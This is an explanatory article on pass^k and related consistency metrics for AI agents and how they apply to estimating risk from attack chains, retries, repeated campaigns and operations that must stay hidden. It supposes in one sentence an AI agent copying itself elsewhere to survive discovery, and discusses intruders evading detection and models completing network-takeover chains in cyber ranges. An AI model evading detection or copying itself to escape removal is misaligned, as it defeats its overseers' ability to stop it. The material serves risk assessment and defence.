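# Pass^k consistency metrics and threats that need an AI to succeed every time

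## What do pass^k, pass@k and a single-attempt score each measure?

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures an AI agent's consistency as the probability that it completes a task in all of k attempts. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, over many steps with little or no human help. An attempt is one complete run at a task, which evaluators score as success or failure. Two older and more common measures use the same kind of runs. The single-attempt score, or pass@1, is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k, or best-of-k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

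The same agent can score very differently depending on the metric. An agent that completes a task half the time has a pass@8 above 99% and a pass^8 below 1%. This matters for safety because developers and governments use capability scores as evidence of what an agent could do if it, or a person directing it, tried to cause harm.

### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, while higher settings give less probable tokens a greater chance. A single agent run involves thousands of these draws, and every token affects the ones after it.

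Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should in theory make them identical. Computers store numbers at limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits of the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, this rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. They ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests a system processes together). For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The variation disappeared when they ran the model at higher numerical precision.

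The same effect can occur without any change in hardware. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is server load. A busy server groups more requests into each batch, and the batch size changes the order of the additions, so a user's result depends partly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

Agents have further sources of variation because they act on something outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors and environment delays among them. The computer the agent works on also affects results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least resourced set-ups.

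Small differences then grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and compared the runs token by token. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Much of this variation cancels out when scores are averaged over 500 tasks, and an agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Scores on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

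A probability of success therefore describes an agent's ability to do a task more accurately than "can" or "cannot", which are misleading at least for tasks of middling difficulty.

### The three scores for one task

Let p be the success rate of one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of the next. The scores are then:

- single-attempt score = p
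- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k and in every other case at least one succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, because all k attempts must succeed

| Success rate of one attempt (p) | k = 1 (all three scores) | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.8% | over 99.99% | 41.0% | 16.8% |
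| 0.95 | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 81.5% | 66.3% |

For any p between 0 and 1, pass@k rises towards 100% as k grows and pass^k falls towards zero, so neither figure can be interpreted without knowing k. Pass^k falls steeply even for good agents. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure in eight attempts. To reach a pass^8 of 95%, it would need to succeed on 99.4% of single attempts.

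Evaluators calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task in a benchmark, then average across tasks. (They estimate both from n attempts at each task, where n is larger than k and c of the attempts succeed.) The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose two agents both have a single-attempt score of 50%, but the first has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while the second always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. The first agent's pass^8 is 0.4% and its pass@8 is 99.6%, while the second agent scores 50% on both.

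Real agents fall between these extremes. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, built on a model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The actual spread is much narrower because the agent solves some tasks reliably and rarely solves others. Raising a benchmark's average score to the power k therefore usually underestimates consistency.

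Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one, which is a fair description of the numbers. Which one to use depends on how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are, and the two measures come from fields where those consequences differ.

### Pass@k and the writing of code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, brought pass@k into wide use. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019). Earlier evaluations often compared a generated program with a reference solution, which is a poor test because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues instead wrote 164 short programming problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test automatically checks that a program gives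 the right output for a given input, and a generated program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2%. The second figure is useful to a programmer, who can run the tests to find a program that works and lose only some computing time on the failures.

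The benefit of drawing many samples depends heavily on having the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests choose the best of k samples. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the tests to choose among them. It solved only 44.5% when one of the 100 was chosen by the probability the model had assigned to the text. Pass@k thus describes a setting where failures do little harm and somebody can recognise a success.

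### Pass^k and the customer-service desk

In customer service, a mistake such as wrongly cancelling a flight does harm in itself, and there is no unit test to filter out bad conversations. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* (June 2024) for tasks that require "reliability and consistency", with customer service as their example. They worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. They also reject methods in which an agent reviews a failed attempt and tries again, arguing that a real agent has only one chance to serve the user.

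One customer in one conversation faces a failure rate of 1 − p, which the single-attempt score already captures. Pass^k reflects the concern of a company whose agent handles the same request eight times and which wants all eight customers to get the right result. Yao and colleagues write of agents that must stay reliable across millions of interactions.

Their benchmark, τ-bench or tau-bench (the name stands for tool-agent-user), puts the agent in a simulated version of that job. Each task has four main parts:

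- **A simulated customer.** A second language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one script a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves the most money.
- **Database tools.** The agent can look up and change records of users, products, orders or flights, but only through a fixed set of functions.
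- **A written policy.** The agent must follow the company's rules. It may exchange items from a delivered order only once, for example, so it has to collect every item before it acts.
- **Automatic scoring.** When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed.

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The researchers used trial runs to revise each script until they believed it allowed only one correct outcome. This lets the conversation vary from run to run while the right answer stays fixed, which a test of consistency needs. In the main experiments, they set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, which meant that much of the variation came from the customer's phrasing. A low pass^k on τ-bench therefore points largely to an agent whose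 success depends on how a request is worded.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break a rule and still pass if the violation leaves no trace in the database, for instance by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm. An agent can also fail because the simulated customer made a mistake, but this seems to be a smaller problem. For the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *τ-bench* (2025), Yao, Shinn and colleagues read samples of 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of simulating the customer, and traced only 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated customer.

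The best agent in the 2024 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks and about 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard for it, a 61% success rate on single attempts would have implied a pass^8 of only about 2%, so GPT-4o too handled some of the tasks dependably. These figures are now out of date. Within about a year, Sierra reported that the best models had passed 80% on single attempts in retail, and agents have improved since. Sierra also says that Anthropic discusses pass^k in its model cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

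OpenAI used a similar measure when it launched the ChatGPT Pro plan on 5 December 2024 (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). The plan included o1 pro mode, a version of the o1 model that spends more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* compared the company's models by "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. This is pass^4 with exactly four attempts per question, though OpenAI did not use that name. The company applied it to competition mathematics, programming contests and doctoral-level science questions, none of which involve a customer or a database. It said it wanted to highlight improved reliability, which it called the main strength of pro mode.

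### From customer service to risk

People who assess the dangers of AI instead use capability scores to judge how likely an agent is to get through a hazard pathway, a sequence of events through which an AI's actions or help could lead to serious harm. They mostly have single-attempt scores to work with, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers compute even those from one run per task.

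Pass^k gives a reason to think that single-attempt and best-of-k scores overstate the risk when a hazard pathway needs unbroken success. Suppose an agent succeeds at each attempt with probability p = 0.8, and a pathway requires eight successes in a row. The single-attempt score is 80% and the best-of-8 score is practically 100%, yet the agent would complete the pathway only about one time in six. Real pathways mostly consist of different steps, not one task repeated, so p^k is only a first approximation to their difficulty. The argument also doesn't apply where an attacker can easily retry a failed step, as a programmer can when code fails a unit test. How much it lowers an estimate of risk therefore depends on which routes to serious harm require success every time.

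## Which hazard pathways need success every time?

A hazard pathway needs success every time only if a single failure stops the whole operation and nobody can restart it. Many pathways don't meet this condition, because an attacker can retry some steps, can reach some goals by more than one route, and may be able to run another campaign (one full attempt at a pathway, from first step to harm) after one fails. Five basic structures cover most cases, and real pathways usually combine several of them.

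| Structure | What harm requires | Example | Closest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Every one of several different steps succeeds | Entering a network, moving through it and stealing data | pass^k |
| Alternative routes | Any one of several routes works | Entering through a deceptive email or a software flaw | pass@k |
| Steps open to retry | Each step succeeds eventually | Writing a program that has to pass a test | pass@k, step by step |
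| Many campaigns | One campaign out of many succeeds | Sending fraudulent emails to thousands of companies | pass@k |
| Unbroken record | Nothing goes wrong for as long as the operation lasts | Hiding in a network for a year | pass^k |

### A repeated task and a chain of steps

Pass^k measures the probability that an AI succeeds at one task in all k attempts. A chain has m different steps, and each must succeed before the next can begin. If every step has the same success rate p and any failure is final, the chain succeeds with probability p^m, by the same arithmetic as in pass^k. Otherwise, the two probabilities can differ.

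Estimating an agent's chance of completing a chain from its average success rate per step can give too high a figure, partly because steps differ in difficulty. A chain can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each of nine steps and a 5% chance at the tenth, it completes the chain less than 5% of the time. Its average success rate across the ten steps is 89.6%, and raising that to the tenth power gives about 33%.

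Consistency on repeated attempts at the same task is also a poor predictor of success on a chain of different tasks. Of the two agents described earlier that both average 50% on a benchmark, the one that always solves the same half of the tasks has a much higher pass^8. Yet if ten-step chains are built from tasks picked at random from a large benchmark, both agents complete about one chain in a thousand on average. The consistent agent completes only the rare chain made up entirely of tasks it can do. Retrying a failed step doesn't help it, because it will fail that step every time, but retries do help the other agent, which has a 50% chance on every task.

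The steps of a chain also affect one another, since a stolen password can make the next step easier and an alarm can make it harder. The correct calculation therefore multiplies conditional probabilities: the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, times the chance of the third given that the first two succeeded, and so on.

### Chains in security and in risk models

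Computer security specialists described attacks as chains long before language models could carry any out. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) borrowed the military term "kill chain" for the stages of an intrusion. They worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which faced patient and well-funded spies. Their chain has seven stages: researching the target, preparing a malicious file, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing a back door, opening a channel for remote control, and acting on the objective, typically by stealing data.

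The intruder has to get through all seven stages, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. With an 80% chance at each stage, an intruder would succeed about 21% of the time, and halving the chance at any one stage would halve the overall chance of success. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that, contrary to conventional wisdom, such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

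Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure to estimate risk from AI. They propose common thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so that outsiders can compare AI companies' safety commitments. For each way of misusing an AI, they multiply the number of attacks a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm from each success.

For an attack with sequential phases, the probability of success is what they call an AND-gate, after the logic circuit that gives an output only when all its inputs are on:

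P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Here each p is the chance that a phase succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, so the formula is exact and does not assume that the phases are independent. Any error comes from the numbers people put into it.

One of their examples is the takeover of a company network. They treat reconnaissance as certain to succeed and give the later phases these probabilities of success: 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving to other machines, 90% for collecting data, 85% for getting the data out and 80% for profiting from the attack. Each phase has at least a 50% chance of success, but multiplying the probabilities gives only an 8.4% chance, or about one in twelve, that the whole attack succeeds.

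Anterola and colleagues also apply the AND-gate to biological weapons. Some stages depend mainly on information, while others depend on physical work or on practical skill that is hard to learn from text. As long as the physical stages stay hard, an AI could therefore make the informational stages almost certain to succeed and barely change the overall probability of success. They find this reassuring but think it may not last, because laboratory automation and AI design tools are lowering the physical barriers. However, none of the work they cite shows an AI completing the whole process.

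### Alternative routes

An attacker who wants to enter a network does not need a deceptive email and a software flaw to work. Either is enough. For steps like this Anterola and colleagues use an OR-gate, which fails only if every route fails:

P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This has the same form as pass@k, with different routes in place of repeated attempts. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each give the attacker a 51% chance of success. Three routes at 20% each give 49%, so a model that included only one of them would understate the chance of passing that step, and of completing the whole chain, by more than half. Anterola and colleagues make this point about the acquisition and delivery stages of a biological attack. They also say that experts still disagree about how far the routes in those stages can substitute for one another.

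An OR-gate can also overstate an attacker's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) adds a third type of gate, called CHOICE, for cases where taking one route closes off the others. In its example, an intruder has two ways to get stolen data out of an organisation, but after using one can't try the other without risking exposure. If each route has a 30% chance of success, the intruder's overall chance is 30%, not the 51% an OR-gate would give.

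They also warn against counting shared steps twice. Suppose an attacker has two ways into a network, each with a 50% chance of working, and a 20% chance of completing everything that follows. The attacker gets in 75% of the time and so succeeds overall 15% of the time. Treating the entrances as two separate attacks, each with a 10% chance of success, would give 19%. The gap widens as entrances are added, because the true figure can never exceed 20%.

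### When multiplying steps gives the wrong answer

Any event looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages, and critics call the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. The article *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%.

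Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's later success does not by itself show that 2% was a bad estimate. There is stronger evidence from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two was at most 25%, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and the estimates for the later stages should have allowed for that.

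The article identifies three errors:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. They estimate each stage from what they know now, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already succeeded. Even those who know the rule find it hard to change their estimates enough.
- People overlook alternative routes, so some of the stages they list turn out to be unnecessary.
- People favour middling probabilities and hesitate to write down 95% or 99%. A longer list of stages then pushes the answer towards zero.

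The first error can be large. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones, and an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time against the weak defences and 30% of the time against the strong. Its average success rate at each step is 60%, and raising that to the fifth power gives an 8% chance of completing five steps. The true chance is about 30%, because the agent completes all five steps against 59% of the weakly defended companies and almost none of the others. An agent that has passed the first step is probably facing a weakly defended company, so its chance of passing the second is 75%. Raising a benchmark's average score to the power k underestimates consistency for the same reason.

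The preference for middling numbers matters just as much in long chains. If an analyst splits a step with an 80% chance of success into two equal parts, each part should get about 89%. An analyst who splits a ten-step chain into twenty steps but still assigns 80% to each will lower the estimate from 11% to 1%, even though the attack has not changed.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid the method altogether, but Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replied that his estimates were conditional, that every step on his list had to go right, and that he could see only one main route to revival. He accepted that it is difficult to imagine several earlier steps having succeeded, and that this is a reason to take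 such predictions less seriously. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who get through each step from first visit to purchase, with fairly good results.

Kaufman's reply applies to many attacks on computers. An intruder must enter a network before moving through it, and a model of the attack should reflect that. For such a model, the fallacy serves as a list of errors to check for. Murray and colleagues build some of these checks into their method. They define each step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps, leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and avoid steps whose failure another step already covers.

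Even careful modellers can get very different answers from multiplying phase probabilities and from testing a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues compare their 8.4% for a network takeover, a product of phase probabilities, with results from a cyber range, a simulated network for testing whole attacks. There, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed the chain in 6 of 10 runs (3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation). They describe the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the gap may come from the phase probabilities, which they borrowed from a model of ransomware attacks, where different phases are difficult. The range also fixes how the attacker gets in, but even with entry treated as certain, the remaining phases multiply to only 14%. Where a test of the whole chain exists, it is better evidence than a product of separate estimates.

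### Retries, and the chance that a failure ends the operation

So far, each step has had one attempt. Allowing one retry per step makes the agent much more likely to complete the chain. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps completes the chain 11% of the time without retries. With two independent attempts at each step, its chance of passing a step rises to 96%, and it completes the chain 66% of the time.

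Retries in an attack are usually limited by the risk that a failure ends the whole operation, for instance by alerting the defenders. A short formula covers the range between unlimited retries and none. (The derivation and the figures in this part and the next are this reference's own arithmetic, not findings from a study.) Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. If the operation survives a failure, the agent tries the same step again without penalty and with the same chance of success.

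Call the agent's overall chance of passing the step S. It can pass in two ways. It may succeed at once, with probability p. Or it may fail without ending the operation, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which puts it back where it started with the same chance S. So:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

A chain of m such steps succeeds with probability S^m. When d = 1, every failure is final and the result is p^m, the same as pass^k with k = m. When d = 0, no failure is final and the agent always gets through in the end. For a chain of ten steps, the formula gives:

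| Chance that a failure ends the operation (d) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 31% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, how often failures are fatal can matter more than how often they happen. An agent that fails half its attempts, but is caught in only one failure out of ten, completes the chain 39% of the time. An agent that succeeds at 80% of attempts, but is caught every time it fails, completes it 11% of the time. The agent's odds of passing a step equal its odds of success on a single attempt divided by d, the probability that a failure is fatal. Cutting d to a tenth of its value therefore helps an attacker as much as multiplying the odds of success on each attempt by ten, and raising d helps a defender in the same proportion.

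Retrying doesn't always take long, either. With d = 0 and p = 0.8, the agent needs 12.5 attempts on average to complete all ten steps. At p = 0.01, it would need about 1,000. That might still be practical if each attempt took seconds, but not if each took a week in a laboratory.

The most important difficulty the formula leaves out is that an agent can retry only if it notices that it has failed. An unnoticed failure, such as a back door that the agent wrongly believes it has installed, can cause every later step that depends on it to fail. Suppose that failures end the operation 10% of the time as before, but that the agent also overlooks 30% of the other failures and never recovers from them. The effective value of d rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and the chance of completing ten steps at p = 0.8 falls from 78% to 41%. Pass@k for computer programs avoids this problem because a unit test shows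 which attempts failed. Some steps of an attack, such as trying a password, give equally clear feedback, but others give very little.

Attempts may not be independent either. If an agent has an 80% success rate because it always completes eight of the ten steps and never the other two, its chance of completing the chain is zero for every value of d. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, by locking an account or using up scarce material.

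### Many campaigns

An attacker whose whole operation collapses may be able to start again elsewhere. If each of N independent campaigns succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^N. In the ten-step chain where every failure is final, q is about 11%. Twenty such campaigns have about a 90% chance of at least one success, and on average they produce about two.

Each campaign here still needs ten successes in a row, and pass^k describes each one correctly. But the risk to society is high because one completed campaign is enough to cause harm. A low pass^k is reassuring only if the number of campaigns is also limited.

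The number of attempts varies widely between pathways. In their illustrative model of worldwide cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year to steal login details with deceptive messages and 12 attempts a year at strategic, national-scale compromise. They give both a 10% chance of success without AI, which means 8 million successes a year for the first and about one for the second. These figures are assumptions, adjusted to fit an estimate of total cybercrime losses, but they show that a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

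AI may raise the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Murray and colleagues' method separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They found that more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed to the increase in risk, and that no single factor drove it. They advise against relying on the exact numbers. Anterola and colleagues add that with fully autonomous agents, the volume of attacks may depend on what the AI can do instead of how many people want to carry them out.

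The 90% figure depends on the campaigns being independent, which is often doubtful when they have the same target. Hutchins and colleagues describe three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin's network in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference, with a malicious attachment, and a similar email arrived the next day. The third attempt, on 23 March, exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The defenders still blocked it, because the attackers reused a back door and an internet address that the defenders had learned to look for from the earlier failed attempts.

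This is one company's account of its own success, and it could not include intrusions that nobody noticed. The effect could still be large. If defenders learned enough from each failed campaign to halve the next one's chance of success, twenty campaigns, the first with an 11% chance, would have only about a 20% chance of at least one success, and further campaigns would add almost nothing. Defenders gain much less when an attacker moves on to new targets, unless the targets share what they have learned.

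Uncertainty about the agent's ability has a similar effect. Suppose the 11% figure reflects a 50% chance that the agent succeeds in about 21% of campaigns and a 50% chance that it cannot succeed at all. The chance of at least one success in twenty campaigns is then about 50%, and more campaigns cannot raise it above 50%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* is named after the general problem that a long list of ways an event could happen can make it look too likely, just as a long list of required steps can make it look too unlikely.

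### Operations that must stay hidden

Some operations resemble pass^k more closely than any chain does. An intruder who wants to stay in a network, for example, has to avoid discovery day after day. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) called this the intruder's dilemma, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response. He contrasted it with the better-known defender's dilemma, in which an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation.

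The same attack can need only one success at first and then need success every time. An intruder trying to get in has many possible victims and needs to succeed against only one. Once inside, he leaves traces on every machine he touches, and a single mistake may be enough for the defender to catch him. Bejtlich observes that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads to more machines.

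Duration has the same effect. If an intruder has a 1% chance of being discovered each day, he has a 95% chance of staying hidden for five days, a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, argues that intruders generally cannot hide "perfectly, continuously, perpetually". It concedes that short intrusions that take little data are harder to detect, but counts limiting intruders to these as good for the defence. That holds for a spy who wants years of access, but is less reassuring when an intruder can do serious damage in an afternoon.

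The intruder's dilemma also depends on defenders looking for intruders. Bejtlich notes that detection requires visibility into the organisation's computers, which security teams often lack because other departments control the machines. Even when defenders discover an intruder, the data may already be gone, or they may remove him from one machine and miss another. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere might also survive the discovery of one copy. So an operation needs to evade detection every time only until the harm is complete, and only if discovery would stop it.

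### Four questions to ask of any pathway

These structures reduce to four questions, and most of the answers depend on the target and the surroundings as well as on the agent.

1. Does one failure end the operation? A benchmark rarely measures this, because a failed attempt there has no consequences. The same failed login may go unnoticed on a neglected server and trigger an alarm at a bank, so an assessor has to estimate d for each kind of target.
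2. Can the agent notice and undo the failure? An error message makes retrying easy. A mistake that shows up only several steps later, or that destroys something the agent needs, makes a step much closer to a one-chance task.
3. How many campaigns are possible? The answer depends on how many people or agents would try, what each attempt costs, and whether defenders learn from failures. Deceptive emails cost almost nothing to send. Sophisticated biological attacks need materials and laboratory work, and successful ones are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero.
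4. Does harm need one success or an unbroken record? Stealing a file takes one success, while secretly controlling a network for a year takes a year without discovery. Where the record matters, an assessor also needs to know how long it must last, since a daily risk that hardly affects a week-long operation can make a year-long one very unlikely to succeed.

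## How is pass^k estimated, and how many attempts does it take?

Evaluators can't observe an agent's true success rate p at a task, so they use the number of successes c in n attempts to estimate how often k attempts would all succeed. Eight successes in ten attempts can give a pass^8 estimate of 2% or 17%, depending on the formula, and neither figure is very reliable.

### The share of subsets without a failure

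The standard estimate for one task, which Yao and colleagues gave when they proposed the measure, is:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. The formula therefore gives the share of k-sized subsets with no failures. The evaluator calculates this share for each task and then averages over the tasks.

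Ten attempts contain 45 subsets of eight. For each number of successes, the table compares the estimate of pass^8 with a simpler calculation, the observed success rate raised to the eighth power.

| Successes in 10 attempts (c) | Subsets of 8 without a failure | Estimated pass^8 | (c/10)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 of 45 | 0% | 6% |
| 8 | 1 of 45 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 9 | 9 of 45 | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 45 of 45 | 100% | 100% |

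The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value, but a single estimate can be far off. An agent with p = 0.8 has a true pass^8 of 0.8^8, or 17%, yet its most likely result in ten attempts is eight successes, which gives an estimate of 2.2%. Any eight attempts chosen in advance all succeed with probability p^8, so the average over all 45 subsets has the same expected value. At p = 0.8, the agent gets ten successes 11% of the time, nine 27% of the time and eight 30% of the time. Weighting the estimates by these probabilities gives 17%, although no single estimate is very close to it.

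The 2.2% therefore describes the ten recorded attempts and is a poor forecast for one task. Agarwal, Das and colleagues at PayPal use the same example in *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities. They interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row would succeed, which is too low if the agent's success rate is about 80%.

### Why k should be well below n

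*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the estimate, which depends on how many attempts two randomly chosen subsets of k attempts share. Any two subsets of eight from ten attempts share at least six, so all 45 subsets together give little more information than one. When k equals the total number of attempts, there is only one subset, so the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%.

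The simpler formula, (c/n)^k, changes less abruptly, and the online explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives it as the way to calculate pass^k, but its results are too high on average. With p = 0.8 and ten attempts, one more success than expected raises the result from 17% to 43%, while one more failure lowers it only to 6%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the formula amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same success can count several times. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) describes the opposite problem for pass@k, where putting c/n into the formula gives a result that is too low.

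Milletarì and Kundu's formulas show how both problems shrink with more attempts. For a task with p = 0.8, where the true pass^8 is 16.8%, they give:

| Attempts run (n) | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate | Average result of (c/n)^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 points | 32% |
| 10 | 30 points | 29% |
| 20 | 18 points | 23% |
| 40 | 11 points | 20% |

Researchers who use pass@k have settled on rough rules for n. *QuestA* (2025) sets n to at least 2k, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that 2k to 4k is enough. The advice carries over to pass^k, because swapping successes for failures turns one variance formula into the other. But it applies to averages over a whole benchmark, where errors on different tasks partly cancel out. On a set of 974 programming problems, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* puts the worst-case margin of error at 2 percentage points at most.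 An estimate for one dangerous task doesn't benefit from this averaging, and even 40 attempts leave a typical error of 11 points.

The estimator is also undefined when k is larger than n. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish an agent with p = 0.99 from one that never fails, yet their pass^100 values are 37% and 100%. Any estimate of pass^k for k larger than n therefore depends on an assumption about how often the agent fails.

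### Why an average score is misleading

Many published results give only an agent's average success rate across a benchmark. Raising that average to the power k usually underestimates consistency, and the gap can be large. Suppose an agent always completes half of the tasks and completes each of the others 20% of the time. It averages 60%, and 0.6^8 is 1.7%. Its real pass^8 is about 50%, because it never fails on the easier half.

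Because p^k curves upwards for any k above 1, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of p^k over the tasks is at least the k-th power of the average p. The two are equal only if every task has the same p. For k = 2, the gap equals the variance of p between tasks. In the example, the average of p² is 0.52, which is 0.6² = 0.36 plus a variance of 0.16.

Pass^8 also has an upper limit, because an agent can't succeed at a task eight times in a row more often than it succeeds on a single attempt. GPT-4o's average success rate of 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from about 2% to 61%. Its actual pass^8 of just under 25% points to a wide spread in success rates between tasks. Yao and colleagues saw such a spread directly in another model, GPT-4 Turbo, when they ran it at least 40 times on each retail task. GPT-4o's pass^8 also means that it can have had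 a success rate of 95% or more on at most about 38% of the tasks, since an agent with a 95% success rate on a task completes it eight times in a row 66% of the time.

An agent with a higher average success rate can even have a lower pass^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 17%, while the agent in the example, which averages 60%, has a pass^8 of 50%. In a risk assessment, the error from raising the average to a power is falsely reassuring. An assessor who relied on the 1.7% figure for the example agent would conclude that it almost never succeeds eight times in a row, when it does so every time on half the tasks, and an attacker may need only one of those tasks.

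### What an unbroken run of successes proves

If all n attempts at a task succeed, the estimated pass^k is 100% for every k up to n. The usual standard error formula then gives zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this does not show that the agent never fails. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times out of ten.

A better approach is to find the lowest success rate that could plausibly have produced the run. Setting p^n, the probability of n successes in a row, to 5% and solving for p gives:

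lower bound on p = 0.05^(1/n)

A less reliable agent would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that p is at least this high. Raising this bound to the eighth power gives the 95% lower bound on pass^8.

| Successes in a row, no failures (n) | p is at least | pass^8 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 9% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 67% |
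| 299 | 0.99 | 92% |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 99% |

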